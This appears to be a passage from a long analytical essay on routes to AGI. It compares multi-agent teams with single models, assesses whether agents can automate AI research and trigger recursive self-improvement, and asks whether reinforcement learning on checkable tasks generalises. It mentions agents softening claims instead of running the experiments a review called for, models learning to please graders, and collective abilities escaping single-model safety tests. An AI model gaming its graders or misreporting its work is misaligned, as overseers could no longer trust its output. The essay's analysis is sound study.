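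**A network.** Finally, Liao and colleagues arrange the agents in a directed acyclic graph, a diagram in which arrows carry the output of one agent to the next and never lead back to an earlier one. They estimate the error as

C(G) × (N ÷ K)^(−1/d_eff)

where d_eff is the typical number of dimensions of a subtask and C(G) adds up how strongly a mistake by each agent affects the final result.

For example, three agents might work in sequence, each adding an error of 0.02. If every handover doubles the accumulated error, the agents' weights are 4, 2 and 1, so C(G) is 7 and the total error is 0.14. If a checker halves the accumulated error at every handover instead, C(G) is 1.75 and the total error is 0.035. Liao and colleagues therefore recommend placing critics after long chains and votes or checks before critical decisions.

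They conclude that the network's error falls "exponentially faster" than the single model's as data or model size grows, provided C(G) is finite. That overstates their result. With the number of dimensions fixed, both errors fall as a power of N, with a larger exponent for the network. The amount of data needed grows exponentially only as dimensions are added. The condition on C(G) is also very weak, since a value of 7 satisfies it but already makes the chain worse than the single model in the shop example.

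### Where the advantage comes from

The comparison between the single model and the specialists is unfair. Liao and colleagues assume that real inputs vary in only a few ways, but they apply this assumption only to the specialists. They treat the single model as if it had to handle inputs anywhere in the full D-dimensional space.

A very simple learner shows why that matters. It answers each new request by copying the answer from the most similar past example. The shop's 10,000 examples vary in only two ways within each task, and so do new requests, so the nearest example is about as close as it would be for a specialist with its own 5,000 examples. Each error is therefore about 5,000^(−1/2), or 0.014, without a router or specialists. Where the two tasks look alike, the learner may copy from the wrong one, but a router would also struggle to tell them apart. The advantage in the formulas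 comes from knowing the structure of the data, which a single model can also learn.

The Average Trap has a similar weakness. The proof assumes that each task's loss is bowl-shaped near its best setting, with one lowest point. A large network usually has many settings that work equally well for a task, and some of them may work well for both tasks. One network can even contain two specialists and a router, because it can compute a rule such as "if this is a pricing question, calculate a price." Liao and colleagues reply that the penalty remains as long as the tasks pull the weights in conflicting directions. Such conflicts can make training harder, but that doesn't mean the finished model must be worse.

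In a mixture-of-experts model, a built-in router activates only some specialized parts of the network for each token. Liao and colleagues accept that their router uses the same principle, but argue that agents go further because they can reason over many steps, use tools and form more complicated networks. Agents can do these things, but routing alone is then no reason to prefer several agents to one large mixture-of-experts model.

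According to *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026), most multi-agent frameworks use the same language model for every agent rather than separate specialists, and vary only the instructions, tools and position in the workflow. A single agent that played all the roles in one long conversation matched their performance at lower cost. This result doesn't show whether teams of different models would do better.

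Even with real specialists, the router has to choose correctly. Suppose a request sent to the wrong specialist produces an error of 1. If the shop's router chooses wrongly 5% of the time, the overall error rises from 0.02 to about 0.07. If it chooses wrongly just over 8% of the time, the advantage over the single model is gone. The right choice may also change during a job, for example after a failed attempt. *Agentic Routing* therefore proposes choosing a model at every step, using the record of the job so far.

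Liao and colleagues say there is a best number of specialists, beyond which routing mistakes outweigh the gains from specialization. Their formula doesn't support this, because both the specialists' error and the routing error rise with the number of specialists, K, so the best number would be one. Dividing the work more finely might lower d_max and so support the claim, but the formula holds d_max fixed.

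Tasks also overlap. Setting prices and estimating delivery times both require knowing the products, so a model can use what it learns about them in one task for the other. Liao and colleagues represent overlap by a number γ, which is 0 for unrelated tasks and 1 for identical ones. By their formula, the specialists in the shop example need 625 times less data than the single model at γ = 0, only 12.5 times less at γ = 0.5, and almost twice as much at γ = 0.9. The claim that specialists need less data whenever overlap is incomplete therefore holds only for extremely small target errors.

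### Teams compared with single agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six tests. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave teams and single agents the same tools and computing budget. Averaged over everything, the teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the average hides very large differences:

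| Test | Single agent's success rate | Change with a team, from worst to best kind |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

These changes are relative. The best team raised the success rate in financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%. In that task, one agent could study company filings while others looked at news and the effects on operations, and a coordinator combined their findings. The Minecraft tasks didn't divide this way. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted it. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although any agent could see both at once, and used up its budget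 on messages.

The financial result is the best evidence here that a team can have a real advantage, because the budgets were equal. But it supports a narrower claim than Liao and colleagues make, because the benefit depended on whether the work could be divided. Small differences on the software and command-line tests mean little because each model attempted only 20 tasks.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If this holds for newer models, there will be fewer reasons to use teams on familiar tasks as single agents improve. Teams could still help on harder tasks, where single agents fail more often. The threshold comes from a statistical model that explains less than half of the variation in results, so it is a rough guide at best.

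Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, explain why a team may do worse. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can read, and M the messages that team members write from it. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarizes. An agent that makes perfect use of the full text should therefore do at least as well as one that sees only the messages.

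They tested this on questions that require several linked facts, with equal limits on reasoning tokens. At 500 tokens, single agents averaged 39.0%, compared with 38.0% for agents that debated and 37.6% for a chain of agents. Debate was well ahead at 100 tokens, but that was too few for the models to produce any useful reasoning.

Real agents don't make perfect use of what they read, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up when the text is long or cluttered. This matters for month-long projects, which can produce far more text than fits in one context. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) lists dividing such material among agents as a benefit of teams. The comparison also leaves out the simplest advantage of a team, which is that a company can use more computing power by running many agents at once.

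### How teams fail

In 2025, Cemri and colleagues created the best-known classification of failures in multi-agent systems. They collected more than 1,600 records of agents at work in seven frameworks and identified 14 kinds of failure, according to *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026). These fall into three groups: poor system design, misunderstandings between agents, and inadequate checking of results. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their conclusion that better models alone won't fix all of these problems, because capable individuals can still fail in a badly organized group. However, their classification doesn't show how often a single agent would have failed at the same work.

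*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives two examples from tasks where agents estimated probabilities. In one, agents who criticized each other's views abandoned a correct minority opinion. In the other, agents late in a chain gave a confident probability without checking whether earlier agents had found any real evidence.

Agents can also fail to use an expert they have. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams of language models that organized themselves fell short of their expert's performance by 6.3% to 41.1%, even when the researchers told them which member was the expert. They looked for a compromise instead of following the expert's advice, and larger teams did this more. Compromising did reduce the damage from a member that gave deliberately bad advice.

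Liao and colleagues blame such failures on badly designed networks. The financial analysis results partly support this view, since a coordinator helped there. But if someone has to design a suitable team for every new kind of task, much of the system's generality comes from the designer.

Very large numbers of agents don't organize themselves well either, at least so far. *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied MoltBook, a social network with more than two million AI agents, by posting difficult questions, puzzles whose clues were spread among several agents, and simple counting games. The network did far worse than individual leading models on the difficult questions, and most of the counting posts received no reply. Agents that responded to the puzzles often combined the clues correctly. MoltBook is a weak test of what a well-run team could do, because its agents don't have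 to answer, but the results do show that a large number of agents isn't enough by itself.

### AGI without a single general agent

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, consider what would happen if agents from many companies worked together. They call the possible result a "patchwork AGI", a network that can do whatever people routinely do, though no single member can do all of it. In their example, one agent coordinates a financial report, another searches for company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth runs code to analyse them.

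One agent with a search tool, a document reader and a command line could do the whole job in the example, which makes it less convincing. Their economic argument is stronger. The most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses have a reason to use cheaper specialist agents and software that chooses between them. Shared standards for connecting agents to tools and to each other make this easier. A network could then become general because people kept adding useful parts, even if no one set out to build AGI.

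Tomašev and colleagues also point out that AI agents can exchange information very quickly and may be copies of the same model, which should reduce conflicts between them. But copies have fewer complementary skills, which the network needs to become general.

Tomašev and colleagues are mainly concerned about safety. Developers usually test one model at a time, so they might miss an ability that appears only when agents work together. Such an ability could emerge gradually, or suddenly when someone introduces a better coordinator. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that regularly solve problems their members can't solve alone, across a wide range of subjects. This precaution makes sense even if a patchwork AGI is fairly unlikely.

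### An advantage or a path

Liao and colleagues call agentic AI necessary for AGI, but even if all the assumptions in their derivation were true, it would show only that specialists learn a known set of tasks from less data than a single model needs. A single model could still reach the same accuracy with more data.

A router can't do better on a task than the best specialist available. Agents that combine their work can do more, as in financial analysis, but any skill they all lack must still come from outside the group. If none of them can learn from experience, for example, passing a job between them won't give them that ability.

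The case for a network is strongest under the economic definition of AGI, because an employer has little reason to care whether one model or fifty did the work. It is weakest under the definition based on learning efficiency, which would require Drexler's development service to create a new specialist from about as little experience as a person needs to learn the job. The comparisons by Kim and colleagues and by Tran and Kiela don't test this, because they measure how well existing models perform when organized in different ways. They show that teams do better on some work that divides well, so coordination is a plausible component of AGI, but they don't explain where new skills would come from.

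## The argument that agents will automate AI research

If no existing agent has a skill, somebody has to find a way to give agents that skill. According to the research claim, agents can do that work, or at least speed it up, without being AGI themselves.

In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the non-profit Forethought Research estimates that fewer than a hundred top researchers produce the biggest innovations in AI. A company with an AI system as good as one of them could run thousands or even millions of copies. Each generation of AI might then design a better one, in what people call an intelligence explosion. The argument has four premises:

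1. Agents can do the tasks that make up AI research.
2. Those tasks are what limits the speed of progress.
3. Each improvement in AI helps research enough to keep the process going.
4. The research produces general ability, and not just systems that are better at research.

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it might not, because even fully automated research can slow down if new ideas become harder to find or if it runs short of something other than researchers.

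### A loop that fades and a loop that grows

Cunningham and colleagues ask under what conditions AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. They measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when training a model of a given ability takes half as much computing power.

Suppose a company has just spent 12 months doubling its efficiency, and each further doubling takes twice as much research work as the one before, because people find the easy improvements first. The company hires nobody and buys no computers. However, each doubling gives it better AI, which raises the speed at which it gets through research work. The outcome depends on how large that increase is:

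| Research speed after each doubling | Length of successive doublings, in months |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times as high | 12, 16, 21, 28 |
| 2 times as high | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 3 times as high | 12, 8, 5.3, 3.6 |

In the top row, progress slows down even though AI helps a good deal. Without AI, the second doubling would take 24 months and the third 48. In the bottom row, progress accelerates, and any number of doublings would take less than 36 months in total. Efficiency would then become infinite within three years, which is impossible, so at some point the increase in research speed would have to shrink. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

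Their general condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

return to research × effect of AI ability on research effort × effect of efficiency on AI ability > 1

Each factor measures how much one quantity changes, proportionally, when another changes. For example, if doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency, the return to research is 1.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also accounts for the delay between an improvement in AI and the faster research it makes possible. If a company needs a year to train each model and put it to work, even a feedback loop strong enough to grow will grow slowly.

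### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern" (*Research acceleration*, 2026). OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

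By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the 3.1 figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still counts as a full workday.

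Success rates are more informative, and OpenAI found that they generally rose between January and July. However, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI agent to judge the outcomes and left out cases where that agent was uncertain. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote, and people still set research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

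None of this contradicts OpenAI's announcement, because its definition of an intern includes human direction. But the need for supervision limits how much work a million copies could do. If each six-hour task needs half an hour of a researcher's attention, one researcher can supervise at most 16 tasks in an eight-hour day, however many agents the company can afford to run.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is level 4 on Anthropic's scale of automation, at which people still supervise the work. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

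Narayanan notes that level 5, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task, is still at 0%. He expects that AI will eventually do whatever people can specify as a task, and that people will do the essential but hard-to-specify work in between. He compares this with programming. In many companies AI already writes nearly all the code, yet software comes out only moderately faster and it is unclear whether users are better off. The comparison is imperfect because an AI company can use an improvement in its own research as soon as it works, without waiting for customers to want it. Still, Narayanan is right that delegating more tasks doesn't necessarily speed up progress.

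### Research questions with no answer key

Agents are very good at research tasks that software can score. In the CORE-Bench test, for example, a model must reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. It is harder to test whether an agent can choose a good experiment or recognize that an idea has failed.

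In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect that a model is receiving different data from the kind it was built for. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and additional computing power for experiments. Researchers from the original team then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. On a scale from 1 to 6, the agents' papers got a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections.

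The agents had little trouble with the engineering. They repaired faulty rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled those of the human researchers. But they gave up on these hypotheses after quick tests with small or artificial datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other had rejected six approaches after 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and wrote a paper arguing that no approach of this kind could work. Both left more than half of their budget for AI models unspent.

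Each agent could ask a second AI to review its drafts. This reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it noticed many of the flaws that the human experts later criticized. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of running the better experiments they needed. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if models can recognize good research before they can produce it, developers might fix this by using the models' judgments as rewards in reinforcement learning. However, both papers were bad, so the experiment didn't test whether the AI reviewer would have recognized a good one.

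Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent found more realistic data but otherwise made most of the same mistakes. It also budgeted badly, but in the opposite way, spending the $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Several members of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. These biases probably don't explain scores this low, since the agents' own AI reviewer rejected the papers too. A bigger limitation is that the study didn't include the strongest models. Anthropic had restricted Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, and GPT-6 Astra came out after the study.

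There is also some evidence that models are getting better at research judgement. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. Anthropic was assessing its own product, though, and an agent that makes good individual decisions may still fail to change course when a week-long project is going badly.

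Kirgis and colleagues accept that agents might accelerate AI development without this skill. Much of the work is improving a known metric, such as a model's training time, so agents can measure whether a change helped.

### How strong the loop is now

To estimate the strength of the loop, Cunningham and colleagues start from past growth. Algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have each roughly tripled every year, so they set the return to research at 1. For AI ability they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into one score. The score rises by about 6.5 points whenever training computing power grows by a factor of 2.7 (the mathematical constant e), and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect. The condition becomes

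1 × (research effort gained per ECI point) × 6.5 > 1

Progress would therefore sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index raised research productivity by about 15% or more.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that, over the past two years, each one-point rise in models' scores has made engineers about 9% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear benefit for engineers. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think this estimate is very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2–4% per point over the same 16 points.

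By the survey's figures, the loop is about three to seven times too weak to sustain itself. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam similarly estimates that it would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger.

But an average over two years can hide a recent change. If productivity had risen from twice to four times its original level during the last four of those 16 points, the recent gain would be about 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They also warn that most of their inputs are uncertain. They say AI companies could provide much better data by publishing how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running agents.

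METR's more recent finding that AI assistance is the main reason for Anthropic's faster progress points the same way. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (November 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, but the share it attributes to AI, perhaps 80%, is a guess. Outsiders can't check it, because METR used unpublished data and Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index.

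If METR is right, AI is already speeding up AI research considerably. This doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, since even a fading loop makes progress faster than it would be without AI. Anthropic's growing resources could also be speeding up its progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the staff of leading AI companies has been growing by a factor of two to three a year, and the world's stock of AI chips by a factor of about 3.3. Separating the loop's effect from these other causes would require showing that progress accelerates by more than the extra staff and chips can explain.

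The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree that progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress requires more research spending than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

### What research needs besides agents

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks. Programming takes four of them, waiting for experiments takes three, and deciding what to try and interpreting the results takes the other three. If agents make the programming ten times faster, the project still takes 6.4 weeks. Even if programming took no time, the project would take six. The parts of a process that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole can get, which is known as Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports such a limit at Anthropic, where people's capacity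 to review code became the constraint as Claude wrote more of it.

Computing power is likely to be the hardest limit to remove. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, and final training runs 10%. A company with a million automated researchers would have far more ideas than it had the computing power to test.

OpenAI's data are consistent with this. In August 2026, security restrictions on Astra cut the number of graphics processors allocated to reinforcement learning with that class of model by 59.2% in a week. Work on other models soon made up for about 85% of the drop, so OpenAI's teams evidently had plenty of experiments waiting.

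But better researchers might need fewer experiments. Agents could find bugs before an expensive run begins, test ideas on smaller models, and stop unpromising runs early. Nobody knows how much computing power this could save. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how well research labour can replace computing power was inconclusive.

More capable AI also earns money that companies can spend on more chips. This creates a second feedback loop, which could in principle sustain an acceleration even if the research loop is too weak on its own. But this loop is slower and depends on investors, electricity and local politics. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States.

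Better algorithms may themselves depend on larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many past improvements helped mainly at large scale. They illustrate an extreme case with the formula

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is AI ability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training computing power. With T fixed at 100, ability reaches 10,000 when A is 100, and no further improvement in the algorithms has any effect. The real relationship is surely less strict. Researchers may have found improvements that work at large scale simply because they were building ever larger models, in which case they could look for other kinds if computing power stopped growing.

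The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more optimistic about what agents can find. According to Noahpinion, he thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at addition to solving famous problems within a few years. The models were extremely persistent and found many relatively easy results that people had overlooked, and Patel expects the same in AI research.

His comparison is most convincing for work such as making existing training code faster, where agents can try thousands of variations and measure each one. These gains may run out quickly. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. If two stages of training each use half the computing power, agents that eliminate almost all the computing needed for one stage reduce the total by only about half.

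### From coding agents to a forecast

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* made the argument widely known. According to Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, the scenario assumes that very strong coding agents speed up AI research and then become research agents that understand experiments better.

AI Futures Project has since built a more detailed model. Its first milestone is the automated coder, which an AI company reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. People could still be choosing the experiments at that point. In the next stage, AI automates research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. After that, AI progress may accelerate towards superintelligence.

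In its update for the first quarter of 2026, the group moved its dates earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount. Their reasons included METR's revised time horizons and the results of newly tested models.

The forecast therefore shares the main weakness of METR's chart, whose tasks are tidier than real work. Naam compared extrapolations of the chart with data OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than 110 times as long as either.

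A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 15 months at METR's fastest rate. If agents' performance on real research tasks lagged behind the chart by a constant 15 months, the automated coder might arrive in 2029 instead of 2028, which would hardly refute the forecast. But Naam found that the gap is widening, which is a more serious problem. If that continues, we can't use the chart to predict when agents will be able to do the work of an AI company's engineers.

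Other forecasts vary widely. In a METR survey from August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth of effective computing power (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. People with a strong forecasting record gave a median of 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028.

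### From faster research to AGI

Even a strong loop might not lead to AGI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to continue. AI companies could therefore see very fast progress in programming, mathematics and training efficiency while their agents remained poor at jobs where results are hard to check.

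Companies also lack records of how people do many of those jobs. An automated researcher can't work out by reasoning alone that a particular supplier sends every invoice twice. It would need data from the firm, or a model that learns such things on the job.

Automated research could matter most for continual learning. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system without this ability might discover a way for models to learn from little experience and update their weights while in use. Progress in narrow abilities could then quickly lead to broad ones.

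A discovery like this wouldn't require an intelligence explosion. If AI only doubles the speed of human researchers, they will still find whatever is missing sooner, even if the loop fades afterwards. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic sees itself on such a path, with people choosing the direction while a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more.

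The claim that agents will help people find the missing parts of AGI has much better support than the claim that agents will find those parts alone. Finding a new method of learning is an open-ended problem. When Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on such problems, the agents could run the experiments but abandoned their best ideas within hours.

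## Whether training on checkable tasks produces general ability

The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were good at engineering, where it is easy to check whether a program runs, and poor at judging which ideas deserved more work. Anyone who expects improved versions of present agents to become AGI has to assume that this gap will close. Companies train agents largely on mathematics, programming and other tasks with checkable results. The premise is that the skills agents gain from these tasks carry over to work whose quality is hard to check, such as managing people, teaching or choosing a research question.

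It is reasonable to hope that training on checkable tasks produces general ability, because splitting a problem into parts, noticing a mistake and trying another approach are useful far beyond mathematics. The model has also learned something about nearly every trade before reinforcement learning begins, and may only need to use that knowledge more carefully. But among people, skill at checkable tasks is only loosely connected to other abilities, since an excellent mathematician can be a hopeless manager.

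### Why a reward needs a check

A unit test is a short program that checks one piece of software. For the online shop with the faulty discounts, it might enter two discount codes on a $100 order and compare the total with the correct one. The test takes a fraction of a second and gives the same result every time. A developer can therefore use it to assign rewards for any number of attempted repairs, and use similar tests for thousands of other bugs.

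If the owner asks instead whether she should start selling to wholesalers, she will learn the result only after a year or two. Even then, she can't tell how much of it came from the strategy and how much from other events, such as a competitor going bankrupt. She also can't repeat the year to compare eight different strategies. She could ask experienced managers to grade the plans, but a model trained on their grades learns to write plans that managers like, which may not be the plans that work.

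*SARL* (2026) calls the reliance on checkable tasks a bottleneck of verifiability. Large parts of the economy involve work that is hard to check, so whether agents can meet the economic definition of AGI depends heavily on whether skill learned on checkable tasks carries over to that work.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning does even in mathematics. It might give a model new abilities, or it might only make the model more reliable at what it could already do now and then. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Researchers run the model n times, count the c correct attempts and calculate

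pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. If two of ten attempts are correct, pass@1 is 0.2. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten, and 56 of them include no correct attempt, so pass@3 is 1 − 56 ÷ 120, or about 0.53. The score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems, while pass@k for a large k measures how many it can solve at all. Training can raise the first and lower the second. For example, a base model might solve problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Its average pass@1 is 6%, and with 256 attempts it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises A to 90% and lowers B to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@256 falls to 50%.

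Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. In one experiment they trained the small open model Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
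|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model is nearly three times as reliable as the base model on new problems, but it solves fewer of them when both get 256 attempts. The table also shows that after step 150, the trained model improved by another 16 points on the problems it was practising but by only 3 on similar problems it had not seen.

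*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that short training runs mostly taught a model to present its answers in the required format, so some of the early improvement may not reflect better reasoning. Much longer training did improve reasoning modestly, raising accuracy from 30% to 41% when graders ignored the format.

To check whether the base model's successes in 256 attempts were lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read its solutions to the hardest problems it had solved in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one solution was sound throughout. In a 30-question competition, the base model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

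Yue and colleagues explain this by comparing language with Go. A program can learn Go from nothing because even random play sometimes wins. Random text practically never solves a mathematics problem, so the training has to start from a model that already produces sensible attempts. Such a model mostly produces attempts that were already likely, and the reward can only reinforce attempts it has produced. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, did widen the range of problems the model could solve, but it requires a stronger model to exist already.

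### What longer training changes

These models were small and received far less reinforcement learning than AI companies give their best models. *BroRL* (2025) cites an earlier project, ProRL, as evidence that prolonged training can expand the range of problems a model can solve.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested ProRL's models with at least 1,024 attempts per question. The second version solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics, but failed on 175 that the base model could solve. Sampling luck affects gains and losses alike, so it can't explain why the losses were more than three times as numerous. One task was to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. On a hard version, the trained model was right 96% of the time on a single attempt and the base model 12%, but both solved every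 question when given 2,048 attempts.

Wu and colleagues also point out that a language model gives every possible token some probability, however small. Strictly speaking, the base model could therefore produce any solution. A "new" ability can only mean one that the base model would not show within a realistic number of attempts. If training takes a solution from one attempt in a million to one in two, it is correct to say that the base model could already produce it, but this is of little practical interest.

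The main obstacle is getting a first success on a problem that the model solves only once in a million attempts. A model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail, so training helps least with the problems beyond its reach. One answer, which *BroRL* explores, is to make more attempts at each problem. If a model succeeds once in 200 attempts, a group of eight attempts contains a success only 4% of the time, but a group of 512 does so 92% of the time.

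Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combined reinforcement learning with worked solutions from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of a model's ability, gave it worked solutions to about 20 of them, and then continued with ordinary reinforcement learning. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points across five models, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it by half a point. The method needs few worked solutions for a small model, but it is unclear who would provide them for the strongest model in the world.

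The best evidence that the training can produce new reasoning strategies comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a model from scratch on an artificial language of letter strings, so they knew everything it had seen. In this language, one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a". The model had to reduce a long string to a single letter, and was rewarded only if that letter was right. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took more text than the model was allowed to write.

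Over thousands of rounds, the model began to combine rules. For example, it turned "bae" directly into "a", a correct step that never appeared in its training data. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts on the two hardest groups of problems. Afterwards, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues got a similar result with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary small language model, on simplifying logic circuits. Some of its shortcuts also worked on a type of circuit that had never required them in training. So a model can assemble new procedures from steps it already knows and use them on problems slightly different from those it practiced on. But two types of logic circuit are much more alike than logic circuits and wholesale strategy.

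In November 2026, researchers still disagreed about whether reinforcement learning expands what a model can do. *What Broke & Why* (2026) states that it doesn't, because the share of problems Qwen3-14B solved at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64) fell from 66.7% to 63.3%, while the share it solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose by 2.1 points. But an average can hide gains on individual problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that some went from unsolvable to solvable, while a larger number went the other way. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes such losses to the model settling on one approach before a rarer, correct one has succeeded often enough to be reinforced. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) reports that learning only from the worse attempts in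 each group preserves most of the variety in the model's answers. If so, at least part of the narrowing is a fault in current methods that developers can fix.

Pass@1 matters more for work without a check. A model that finds one good proof in 256 attempts is useful to a mathematician with a proof checker, but the shop's owner has no way to tell which of 256 strategies is the good one. Even on the pessimistic reading, training that makes a good answer come first would be very useful to her. But that training needs someone or something to pick out the good strategies.

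### Puzzles that get longer

Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks do well on problems close to their training data and fail on problems outside it. Apple's paper *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) seemed to support him. It tested reasoning models on four puzzles that researchers can make harder in small steps. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The other two involve jumping checkers and restacking blocks.

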